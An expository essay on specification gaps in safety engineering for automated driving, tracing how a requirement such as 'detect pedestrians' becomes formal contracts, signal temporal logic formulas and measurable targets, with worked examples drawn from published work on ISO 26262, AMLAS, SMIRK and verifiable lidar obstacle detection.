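# Specification gaps: from natural-language safety requirements to formal contracts tested before deployment

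## Requirements, specifications and what it means to verify one

A safety requirement states, usually in ordinary language, what a system must achieve in the world, such as that a car must not hit people. A specification states how the system must behave at its interfaces, and is precise enough to check. Engineers who want to prove properties of a system, or test it automatically, write a formal contract. This is a specification in a language with mathematical semantics, and it pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees by the component. Meaning can be lost in each translation. A specification gap is a difference between what the requirement was meant to ensure and what the formal contract demands. A system with such a gap can satisfy the contract and still be unsafe, or violate it and still be safe.

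In automatic braking for pedestrians, a camera films the road and a perception component, usually a trained neural network, turns the images into labelled objects ("pedestrian, 22 m ahead"). Other software uses those labels to decide whether to brake. The network learned its task from example images, so no programmer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like.

### From a hazard to a test

The car industry has a set procedure for getting from a feared accident to a test. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the version in ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers first look for hazards, meaning events or states of the system that can lead to a crash. If the crash to prevent is the car hitting a pedestrian, the hazard is that the car drives on while someone stands in its path. The engineers assess the risk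 and set a safety goal, such as that the car shall stop in time for any pedestrian ahead. From the goal they derive functional requirements (detect pedestrians, apply the brakes), then technical requirements (which sensors, how much of the available time each part may use), then requirements on hardware and software. The chain ends with a specification for a single component, for example (with invented figures) that the perception component reports a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds of that person coming within 25 m. Testers can check this by feeding the component recorded or simulated scenes and timing its reports.

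Two further standards cover ground that ISO 26262 leaves open.

- **ISO 26262** deals with hazards that come from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming fault. It prescribes how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and test each function, in proportion to the risk.
- **ISO 21448**, or SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, through the limits of sensors and algorithms or through foreseeable misuse. It was still a draft when Salay and Czarnecki wrote, and the published version also counts "insufficiency of specification" among the causes.
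- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, deals with AI elements in road vehicles. Its subject is unsafe vehicle behaviour that stems from errors in those elements or from outputs that are not good enough for the task.

If a detector misses people in dark coats because its training images contained few of them, it is still working as built, so the second and third standards are the ones that apply.

### The environment in the argument

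Nothing in the chain so far guarantees that meeting the specification at the bottom will achieve the goal at the top. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes what would guarantee it. The paper separates the machine, meaning the hardware and software to be built, from its environment, and places requirements wholly in the environment, where people feel the effects. Zave has since put this more strongly on her website, writing that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

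Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot enforce this directly because it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. They therefore look for facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Visitors must push before they can enter, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. From these facts they derive an instruction that refers only to signals. Once the pushes have used up the coins, the software must lock the barrier in less than 760 milliseconds.

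That instruction obeys the three rules Jackson and Zave set for a specification. It mentions only events that the machine shares with the environment, it constrains only what the machine controls, and nobody has to know the future to carry it out. They write R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for the properties of the environment, and the relation they want is

E, S ⊢ R

which reads: if the environment is as E describes and the machine behaves as S describes, then R follows. R and S express wishes. E states facts, or what the engineers take to be facts. (Jackson and Zave concede that their own derivation for the turnstile is too informal to count as a proof.)

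The same reasoning works for the car. Let E be the assumptions that the car travels at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), that the road allows it to brake at 5 m/s² or more, and that the pedestrian is in view at 25 m and does not walk towards the car. Let S be the specification that the perception component reports the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds and that the brakes engage within another 0.5 seconds. The car covers at most 5 m before the report, another 5 m before the brakes engage, and v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 m while braking. It therefore stops within 20 m, at least 5 m short of the pedestrian, so R follows from E and S.

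If rain limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop after the brakes engage but has only 15 m. It hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s, even though every component satisfied S. If the road is dry but the perception component takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, the car stops 2 m short of the pedestrian, yet the component has violated its specification. Both cases are specification gaps. The first is dangerous, and the second wastes time because someone will repair a detector that was good enough for that street.

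The rain case also shows how a gap stays hidden. Jackson (1997) writes in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification should give the implementer enough to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". This is convenient because the people who train the detector don't need to know anything about tyres or wet asphalt, but it also means they have no reason to spot a false assumption about either.

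### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. In formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of systems, this usually means checking whether a model M of how the system works satisfies a formula φ for what it should do (Rozier, *Specification*). In the ISO 26262 process, engineers verify repeatedly, checking each level of the design against the specification from the level above.

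Validation checks that the specification is the right one. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a 2025 seminar that Chechik, Kang and colleagues edited, a working group described validation as ensuring that a formal model corresponds to the real world or to what the stakeholders have in mind. The braking system in the rain would pass verification and fail validation. So would a system built to a mistaken safety goal, however carefully engineers verified each level below that goal. A computer can often do verification because it compares two written things. Validation compares a written specification with something like a wet road or a person's intention, so proof alone cannot establish that the two match.

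### Ground truth and the operational design domain

Even verification is complicated for a perception component, because its requirements describe the street and the component receives only an image. The requirements depend on the ground truth, meaning what is really in the scene, but the component has no direct access to it, just as the machine in the zoo example had no direct access to visitors' entries. Under Jackson and Zave's first rule, "report a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds of that person coming within 25 m" is therefore not strictly a specification. Engineers write such statements anyway because they have no better way to say what a detector is for. They can check a detector against these statements in a simulator or on hand-labelled recordings, where ground truth is available, but a car in traffic has no ground truth to check its detections against.

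Many of the assumptions in E belong in the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, speeds and weather. An ODD of "dry roads, up to 36 km/h" would have made the assumption about braking explicit, and someone would have been responsible for keeping the car off wet roads. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observed in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that most automated driving systems then under consideration for deployment depended on a carefully defined ODD, because without one, specifying correct behaviour becomes intractable.

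Even within an ODD, much remains unspecified. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left at the first opportunity, without cutting in. A human driver can follow that rule as written, but a test program would need a distance. Another rule forbids pulling out if it would make another driver slow down. Stating that rule for a machine requires assumptions about what the other driver might do. Any safety argument that relies on those assumptions fails if they prove false on the road.

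### Reading a formula in signal temporal logic

Formal contracts for cars often use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it, and its early industrial uses were in checking simulated electronic circuits. The basic unit is a predicate, a condition on a signal that is true or false at each moment, such as "gap ≥ 6 m". Predicates combine through "not", "and" and "if … then" (written →), and through operators that refer to time. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, define the two most common ones as follows:

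- □[a,b] φ, "always", holds at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually", holds at time t if φ holds at one moment or more from t + a to t + b.

A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true.

Let d be the true distance to the pedestrian in metres, and c the network's confidence, between 0 and 1, that a pedestrian is there. Suppose that a confidence of 0.6 counts as a report. Over the first second of a run, the specification for the detector becomes

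□[0,1] ( d ≤ 25 → ◇[0,0.5] c ≥ 0.6 )

The formula means that at every moment of that second, if the pedestrian is within 25 m, the confidence reaches 0.6 at that moment or within the next half second. Here is a run at 10 m/s, with a reading every quarter of a second.

| Time (s) | d (m) | c | d ≤ 25? | c ≥ 0.6 within 0.5 s? | "If … then" holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
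| 0.25 | 27.5 | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.3 | yes | yes, at 1.0 | yes |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 0.4 | yes | yes, at 1.0 | yes |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.7 | yes | yes, at once | yes |
| 1.25 | 17.5 | 0.8 | | | |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.3 | | | |

The first two rows hold because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The next three hold because a report arrives in time. All five rows hold, so "always" holds and the run satisfies the formula. The last two rows lie outside the first second, and the table includes them only because the half-second windows extend that far. Had the confidence at 1.0 been 0.5, the row for 0.5 would have failed, since its window contains only 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. One failed row is enough to make the whole formula false, even with a perfectly good report a quarter of a second later. (Strictly, STL refers to every instant and the table only to samples.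 Kenwright and colleagues use a version of the logic that counts in fixed steps, which agrees with the original under certain conditions.)

The formula accepts this run even though confidence falls back to 0.3 at 1.5 seconds, just as the brakes should engage, because "eventually" requires only a single good moment. Nesting the operators fixes this. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, nest them for a circuit whose signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. For the detector, the part after the arrow would become ◇[0,0.5] □[0,1] c ≥ 0.6. This means that within half a second, a full second must begin in which confidence stays at or above 0.6. The run in the table violates that version.

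The result of a check therefore depends heavily on which formula and numbers the specification's author picks. Kenwright and colleagues simulated a car following another that brakes to a standstill. The follower never came closer than 6 m, so it satisfied a formula with a safe gap of 6 m, but it violated the same formula with a gap of 10 m. Evaluating an STL formula can also give a number, the robustness, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes as "how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula". That number also depends on the chosen threshold.

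If a requirement says a property must always hold, with no time limit, one violation while the system runs is enough to show that the system fails it, but no finite observation can confirm that the system meets it.

### Specification as the bottleneck

Rozier calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. Her evidence comes from work on the design of an automated air traffic control system, where preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours and model checking, the automated search through a model's possible behaviours, took less than 10 hours of computing. In a follow-up with many candidate designs, the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each. The comparison is not quite clear-cut, because the inputs included the model of the system as well as the formulas, and an hour of an engineer's time is not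 equivalent to an hour of computing. Rozier would reply to the first point that the model may stop being a burden, because synthesis tools can in principle construct a correct design from a formula, though someone still has to supply the formula.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the software verification and testing recommended by ISO 26262 is still possible without a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and asked whether an engineer could still apply it. About half of the weighted total remained, even assuming that the engineer could read and understand the implementation, which is a generous assumption for a neural network.

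In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods met for a seminar on specifications at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and found that they did not agree on what the word means. Some used it only for a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others would have applied it to almost any software artefact, including code. They decided to discuss the properties a specification may have, such as whether it is formal or readable. The organisers, Chechik and colleagues, also write that little is understood about what makes a specification "correct" or how to check that it reflects its user's intent, even though their tools all start from a specification.

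Speakers at the seminar differed on how hard it is to specify learned components. Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University described the "missing spec" problem, in which a network trained on data comes with no formal specification, but she thought one could often be found elsewhere. If a network brakes a car according to its distance from an obstacle, engineers may well know the critical distance and can write the specification around it. Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia was more doubtful about networks that take in raw images, where it can be very hard to state precisely which inputs a requirement covers. The pedestrian detector is one of these networks. The condition "d ≤ 25" is easy to write, but nobody has a formula for it in terms of pixels.

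## Why "detect pedestrians" cannot be verified as written

A tester cannot check "detect pedestrians" as written because the phrase leaves out information, such as the distance at which detection has to work, and because nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms that a computer could apply to an image. Engineers can supply the missing information by choosing numbers, but "pedestrian" would still be undefined.

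### What numbers can supply

A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image, even those of an empty road, detects all pedestrians. So does one that reports each person a split second before the car hits them. To rule these out, the requirement needs a limit on false alarms, a range and a maximum delay. It also needs a tolerated miss rate, since no trained network finds everyone, and a rule for how much of a person must be visible before failing to report them counts as a miss. With invented figures, a fuller version might require the component to report, within 0.5 seconds, any pedestrian who is within 25 m and at least half visible. It might allow at most one miss per 10,000 such pedestrians and one false alarm an hour.

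Suppose the detector fails to report a boy coasting past on a kick scooter. Even if the requirement includes all the necessary numbers, the tester cannot tell whether this counts as a miss. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" impossible to specify completely, even though it includes a distance, because it is unclear which conditions together make something a pedestrian.

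An error rate measured against human labels still depends on how the labellers define "pedestrian". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls it "relatively straightforward" to specify an error rate for object detection in images. But its definition assumes a function f that gives the true label of every image, and the error is the total probability of the images on which the network disagrees with f. If people label the same image differently, part of the error remains whatever network one trains. Suppose that 1% of images show someone on a kick scooter and that 30% of labellers do not count such a person as a pedestrian. Even the best possible detector will then disagree with the labels on 0.3% of images. Clearer instructions to the labellers would reduce that figure, but whoever writes them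 has to define "pedestrian".

### The argument from human categories

Salay and Czarnecki take the core of their argument from Spanfelner and colleagues, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems.

1. The level-by-level verification in ISO 26262 establishes safety only if the specification of each component is complete.
2. A car drives among people, so it must recognise human categories such as "pedestrian". Rules capture these categories only in part, and conveying the rest takes examples.
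3. A set of training examples cannot replace the missing rules. It contains finitely many cases, whereas a specification covers every possible input.
4. Therefore nobody can show that a pedestrian detector conforms to its specification, or trace its behaviour back to the hazards it is supposed to prevent.

The third step is hard to dispute. Training does not verify the network either, because it fits the network to the same examples it would have to be checked against. Salay and Czarnecki add that the examples may under-represent dangerous situations, which are often rare, and that the streets may change after the examples are collected.

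For the second step they cite only one work on human categories, but engineers' experience is consistent with it. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observe that engineers usually list the relevant objects by example ("cars, bike, pedestrians, wheelchairs, and so on") and ask when such a list is complete enough. They also note that perception software might need retraining because pedestrians had started to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, so even a good description of what pedestrians look like can go out of date.

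The difficulty of specifying pedestrian detection comes from the task itself, so a programmer who wrote a detector by hand, without a neural network, would face it too. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) distinguish the problems of a particular AI technique from those of the task, and they treat specifying the function as a problem of the task.

The first step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. Rueß and Burton confirm that current certification regimes demand correct and complete specifications before a system goes into operation. But for Salay and Czarnecki, a complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and safety seldom requires that much. A detector that mistakes a distant lamp post for a person usually does no harm. Most replies to the argument try to work with a partial specification.

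### Two legs, two arms and a height limit

To show what rules can and cannot do, Salay and Czarnecki propose a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for an object to be a pedestrian. The sufficient condition is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. The necessary condition is that it is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. They say both conditions hold only "with high likelihood", since hard cases can be exceptions.

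| Case | Limbs, torso, head, standing? | Under 8 feet? | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user crossing the road | no | yes | nothing |
| Mannequin in a shop window | yes | yes | report a pedestrian |
| Person behind a parked car, head and shoulders visible | no | yes | nothing |
| Street performer on stilts, 2.6 m tall | yes | no | report and do not report |

Salay and Czarnecki themselves mention the wheelchair user. The sufficient condition does not apply to someone who is sitting, and the necessary condition only prevents the detector from ruling out objects because of their height. A detector can therefore satisfy both conditions whether it reports every wheelchair user or ignores them all.

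With the mannequin, the sufficient condition gives the wrong answer. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding context, for instance that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. This takes care of the window but not of a mannequin that a shopkeeper has put out on the pavement, and the detector now has to recognise shop windows as well. (The stilt walker is my favourite kind of trouble for a rule-writer to meet early: the two conditions contradict each other, so no detector can satisfy both.)

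If only the head and shoulders of the person behind the parked car are visible, the conditions don't determine whether the detector must report a pedestrian. If the car hides the person completely, a detector that reports nobody has classified the image correctly, but it hasn't met the safety requirement, which covers pedestrians on the street whether or not they appear in the image.

### The grounding problem

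Suppose that the sufficient condition were accurate. A tester would still have to check it against an image, which is a grid of coloured dots. Salay and Czarnecki write the condition in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "not", "there exists" and named properties. In outline, their formula is

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

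In words, image I shows an object and contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and the limbs and torso connect. The logic is precise, but to evaluate the formula someone has to determine which groups of pixels are legs. "Leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" are human categories, just as "pedestrian" is. Defining a leg by its knee and foot only moves the problem to knees and feet. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

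The formula also omits the standing posture and leaves the head out of its list of connected parts. These specification gaps hardly matter in an illustration, but they show how easily a condition changes when someone translates a sentence into a formula.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest specifying pedestrians in a language closer to images. A jointed wire-frame figure expresses roughly what people mean by a body, and a program can try to fit it to the pixels. The technique they cite, the Deformable Part Model, has worked for pedestrian detection. But the program learns part of the model from examples, so the specification depends on a training set, which it was supposed to replace. They accept this because people can at least inspect the wire-frame and judge its limits.

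### How much of the old procedure remained in 2018

Salay and Czarnecki's weighted count of the ISO 26262 methods that an engineer can still apply, mentioned earlier, follows a simple formula. C(m) is 1 if method m remains usable under a given condition and 0 if it does not. The weight R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at risk level a and 1 if it merely recommends it. The score for that risk level is

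S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

and they averaged it over the standard's four risk levels. If there were only three methods, with weights 2, 2 and 1, and the lack of a specification ruled out one of the weightier two, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6. Their results were as follows.

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
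| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testing is hardly affected when nobody can interpret the implementation, because a tester mostly compares outputs with the specification. But verification becomes much harder, since methods such as code inspection and walkthroughs require someone to read the implementation.

A neural pedestrian detector fits neither row because it lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable implementation. Any method that works without either should also work when the engineer has one of them, so the detector's scores can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

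These figures count methods, not the faults those methods would find, so a score of 0.5 does not mean half the safety. They also predate ISO/PAS 8800 by six years. Salay and Czarnecki were adapting a standard written for programmed software, and their scores show how badly its methods fitted learned components. The scores cannot serve as an estimate for a manufacturer that also follows ISO/PAS 8800.

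### Partial specifications and human eyesight

Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers still write the strongest partial specification they can find, together with requirements on the training and test data. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, though it may leave some outputs undetermined. The two conditions on legs and height are examples.

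Invariants are more useful ones. If F is the detector and g is a change to the image, then g is an invariant of F if

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

For example, the transformation g might shift the image one pixel to the right or add snow. Checking such a rule requires no definition of "pedestrian", because it compares the detector's outputs only with each other. Engineers can also use g to produce extra training images, since a labelled street scene keeps its label when a program adds snow.

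However, invariants alone are a weak requirement, because a detector that never reports anyone satisfies them all. They can also require wrong answers if applied literally. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right a few thousand times moves the pedestrian out of the frame, but the rule still requires the same answer. The same problem arises if a program keeps adding snow until the image is white. Someone therefore has to decide how much change the rule covers.

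*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect what people recognise in it, it should not affect the component either. The paper measures change on a scale from 0 to 1, based on an existing formula for how much worse a picture looks to people than the original. Changes that are invisible or that improve the picture count as 0. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, to find the point at which people began to do significantly worse than on the originals.

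For frost, that point was 0.84, so the requirement is that a component must be at least as accurate on pictures with up to 0.84 of frost as on the originals. A second kind of requirement is that the component must keep giving the same label after the change, which a tester can check without ground truth.

The researchers applied the requirements to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. In their worked example, they tested ResNet50, a widely used network, on images with added noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the network had to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy had not fallen at all. It failed because the upper limit of the estimate was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.45 points. The test is severe because, with that much sampling error, ResNet50 would have needed to do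 about one point better on noisy images than on clean ones.

In another respect the requirement is lenient, because it compares the component only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 satisfies the accuracy requirement by recognising one picture in three both before and after a change in brightness. A pedestrian detector that misses two people in three could pass in the same way. The ResNet50 example fails the second requirement, since only five of the six changed pictures kept their original label, but a network that was consistently wrong would pass it.

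The thresholds also apply to only one task and one kind of picture. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on one collection of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. All of these experiments concerned cars, so a manufacturer would have to repeat them for pedestrians. The idea can be used beyond classifying whole pictures, since Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) had demonstrated an earlier version on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. But the requirement sets no standard for conditions in which people fail. If nobody can make out a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, the detector doesn't have to either, even if better sensors could.

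The method leaves the undefined concept to human judgement, so a car is whatever people label as a car. This seems a sensible way to define a human category, but it means that wheelchair users are protected only if the labellers thought of them.

### Letting a simulator define the word

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) starts from the requirement that a car detects and avoids all pedestrians in any image that contains them, whatever the weather or camera angle. Stating this formally would require describing the set of all such images, and no exact description exists. A flawless way of telling which images contain pedestrians, and where, would make the detector unnecessary. *CAMUS* instead bases its specification on a simulator, where someone has already decided what a pedestrian is.

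They therefore describe the images indirectly. Let s be a list of settings for the simulator, such as one pedestrian at 22 m in light rain. The simulator g turns the settings into an image g(s), and the perception component p tries to recover the settings from the image. The strictest requirement is

p(g(s)) = s for every possible s.

A more realistic version tolerates an error of up to ε, so that ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. A pedestrian is now whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. Ordinary simulator testing tries only some of the settings, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues want to prove the property for all of them by translating the network into logical formulas and giving these to an automatic solver.

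In the paper's tiny example, the simulator is a short script that places one-pixel obstacles in a black-and-white picture, and the network must raise an alarm if a white pixel appears in the lower half. Even a 9 × 9 picture has 2⁸¹ possible versions, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is why the paper proposes a solver instead of a list of tests. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the experimental section defers the results to a later version. The paper also has no general method for translating a simulator into formulas, and it leaves the translation of a realistic one, with rendered weather and thousands of settings, entirely to future work.

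Even with a perfect solver, the strict requirement cannot hold if the parked car can completely hide a pedestrian. Suppose two lists of settings differ only in whether a pedestrian is hidden there. Both produce the same image, so the component must give the same answer for both. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that the tolerant version does not need different settings to produce different images. This is true only if the lists that share an image are at most 2ε apart, because one answer must lie within ε of both. To allow for the hidden pedestrian, ε would have to be at least half the difference that the pedestrian makes. The practical remedy is to require detection only of visible people, and someone must then specify how much of a person counts as visible.

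The larger sacrifice is any guarantee about real streets, because a proof would cover all the images that the simulator can generate, but only those. If the simulator's designers left out wheelchairs, a component could satisfy the requirement without ever detecting a wheelchair user. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that the images must be realistic and sufficiently varied. Nobody can formally prove that they are, because the proof would need a description of real images, which is what was missing originally.

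### Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle"

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the car's perception system ignored her because it kept changing its classification of her and had little confidence in any classification. The system did not need to classify her correctly to determine that the car should avoid her.

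Salay and Czarnecki had made a similar proposal. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" is easier to specify than the pedestrian requirement, and it is stronger because every pedestrian is an obstacle. They argued that manufacturers should check whether each safety requirement can be completely specified and, if it can, write an ordinary program to meet it. A learned component could still make the driving smoother, but safety would not depend on it.

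Bansal and colleagues give a mathematical reason why avoiding a collision does not require classification. A journey succeeds if the car reaches its destination without entering any obstacle. Staying outside every obstacle is the same as staying outside the total area they cover, so a controller given this area at each moment does not need to distinguish people from lorries.

They then analysed an existing program that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The program works upwards through each vertical column of measurements and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and a sudden change above a threshold (10° in their evaluation) marks an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues proved that, for an upright object on level ground and with exact measurements, the program detects the object if and only if one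 of two things is true:

- at least two beams hit the object, or
- one beam hits it, and the slope from the last point on the road to that point exceeds the threshold.

Two hits are always enough because the slope between them is 90°, so the slope must jump by at least 45° either there or one step earlier.

Suppose the sensor is 2 m above the road, neighbouring beams point 5°, 4.5° and 4° below the horizontal (invented angles), and an object stands 25 m away. The lowest beam hits the road at 22.9 m. The other two reach the object's position at heights of 3 cm and 25 cm. Both hit anything taller than 25 cm, and the program detects it. Only one hits a plank 10 cm high, at a slope of less than 1° from the road hit, and the program takes the plank for road. The wheelchair user, the mannequin and the stilt walker all count as obstacles, without anyone having to define a leg. Since lidar measures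 distances directly, the requirement also comes much closer to meeting Jackson and Zave's rule that a specification should mention only what the machine shares with its environment.

The proof holds only if the beams return, which excludes rain, fog, dust and some very reflective or transparent surfaces. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the object, which excluded anything closer than 6.7 m to the main sensor on the cars that Bansal and colleagues studied. They extended the analysis to slopes, raised objects and measurement noise.

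They also tested the program on 16 recorded street scenes, all in clear weather. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away to meet the condition and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to oversized or misplaced labels and 10 to one vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no misses. The result is encouraging, although the people who judged the doubtful cases were also the program's advocates. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, which objects in successive frames are not, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in 2,500.

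The engineers mostly give up comfort and foresight. A cardboard box is also an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for every box will annoy its passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Bansal and colleagues leave the reduction of false alarms to future work. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it matters a great deal which one is a person.

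The mathematical argument also assumes that the controller knows where the obstacles will be at each future moment. Without classification, the controller cannot tell a post at the kerb from a child who may run into the road, so it has to assume that anything might move. It may then barely move down a street with parked cars. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that classification helps with prediction, but they treat it as a matter of performance, not basic safety.

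The parked car shows the limits of that division. Under their requirements, a detector need not report an object that is fully hidden behind another, because a car that avoids the nearer object cannot hit the farther one. This is true for a single frame, but the car from the earlier example, travelling at 10 m/s, needs up to 20 m to stop. If someone steps out from behind the parked car 12 m ahead, the moving car cannot stop in time, even though its detector has reported every obstacle it was required to. A driver who had seen a ball roll into the road would already have slowed down.

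## Measurable requirements for a pedestrian detector

"Pedestrian" has no complete definition, but engineers have to decide whether a detector is good enough to build into a car. In practice, they accept the definition used by whoever labelled the test images or built the simulator, and set numerical targets for how closely the detector must agree with it. Regulators instead test the whole car by driving it at a dummy.

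### From a need to a rule about boxes

A detector usually marks each person in an image with a bounding box, an upright rectangle around them, so requirements for detectors tend to become requirements for boxes. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. In the example, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, and the requirement goes through three versions.

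1. When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to it "in their correct position".
2. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. The component must also locate a specified feature to within 5 pixels and identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

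A tester with labelled images can check the second version, but it is a strange substitute for the first. If the smallest box around a woman at the crossing is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box may measure up to 44 by 110 pixels. The rule sets no minimum size, so a box around only one of her shoes passes. A detector that draws no boxes also passes, and only the accuracy target in the third version rules it out.

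Changing the unit from metres to pixels also makes the accuracy requirement stricter at short range. On a camera that spreads 752 pixels over a 45° view, 5 pixels correspond to a sideways error of about 28 cm at 50 m but less than 6 cm at 10 m. The stricter requirement may well be desirable, but nobody in the example derives it from what braking requires.

Hawkins and colleagues call this kind of specification gap a "semantic gap". They propose checking the rules against the original need, either through expert review or by simulating a system that obeys the rules. Simulation is the more thorough check if the simulated detector only just obeys the rules, since a detector that draws boxes around shoes would soon cause a crash in the simulation.

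### SMIRK's requirements

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a complete system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and published the code, data and safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system for rural roads, and it runs only in a simulator. Its main requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent".

A radar first reports an object and estimates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects anything that looks too different from the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The first network serves the "if" in the requirement and the second serves the "only if". For the two together, the main numerical targets are:

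- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 m
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m
- at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, at most one miss of any pedestrian within 80 m
- an error of at most 50 cm in the pedestrian's position.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from the AMLAS example and confirmed by experiment that it worked for SMIRK. The experiment shows that the target is achievable, but nobody calculated it from an acceptable risk of hitting a pedestrian.

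In SMIRK, a pedestrian is one of eight figures in the simulator's catalogue. The operational design domain allows at most one of them at a time, in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. It excludes people sitting or lying on the road, so the wheelchair user from the earlier examples is still unprotected, although this time the engineers have stated the exclusion explicitly.

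### Precision, recall and overlap

To score the detector, a program compares its boxes with the true ones, which the simulator supplies. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one of them)

Intersection over union is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as correct from 0.5 upwards. If the true box is 40 by 100 pixels, a predicted box that covers exactly its upper half scores 2,000/4,000, or 0.5, and passes. A box that surrounds the person but is 41% too large in both dimensions also just passes. The AMLAS rule is much stricter about oversized boxes. It allows at most 10% excess in each dimension, and a surrounding box at that limit scores 1/1.21, or 0.83. SMIRK applies the 10% rule to the labels in the data, not to the detector's output.

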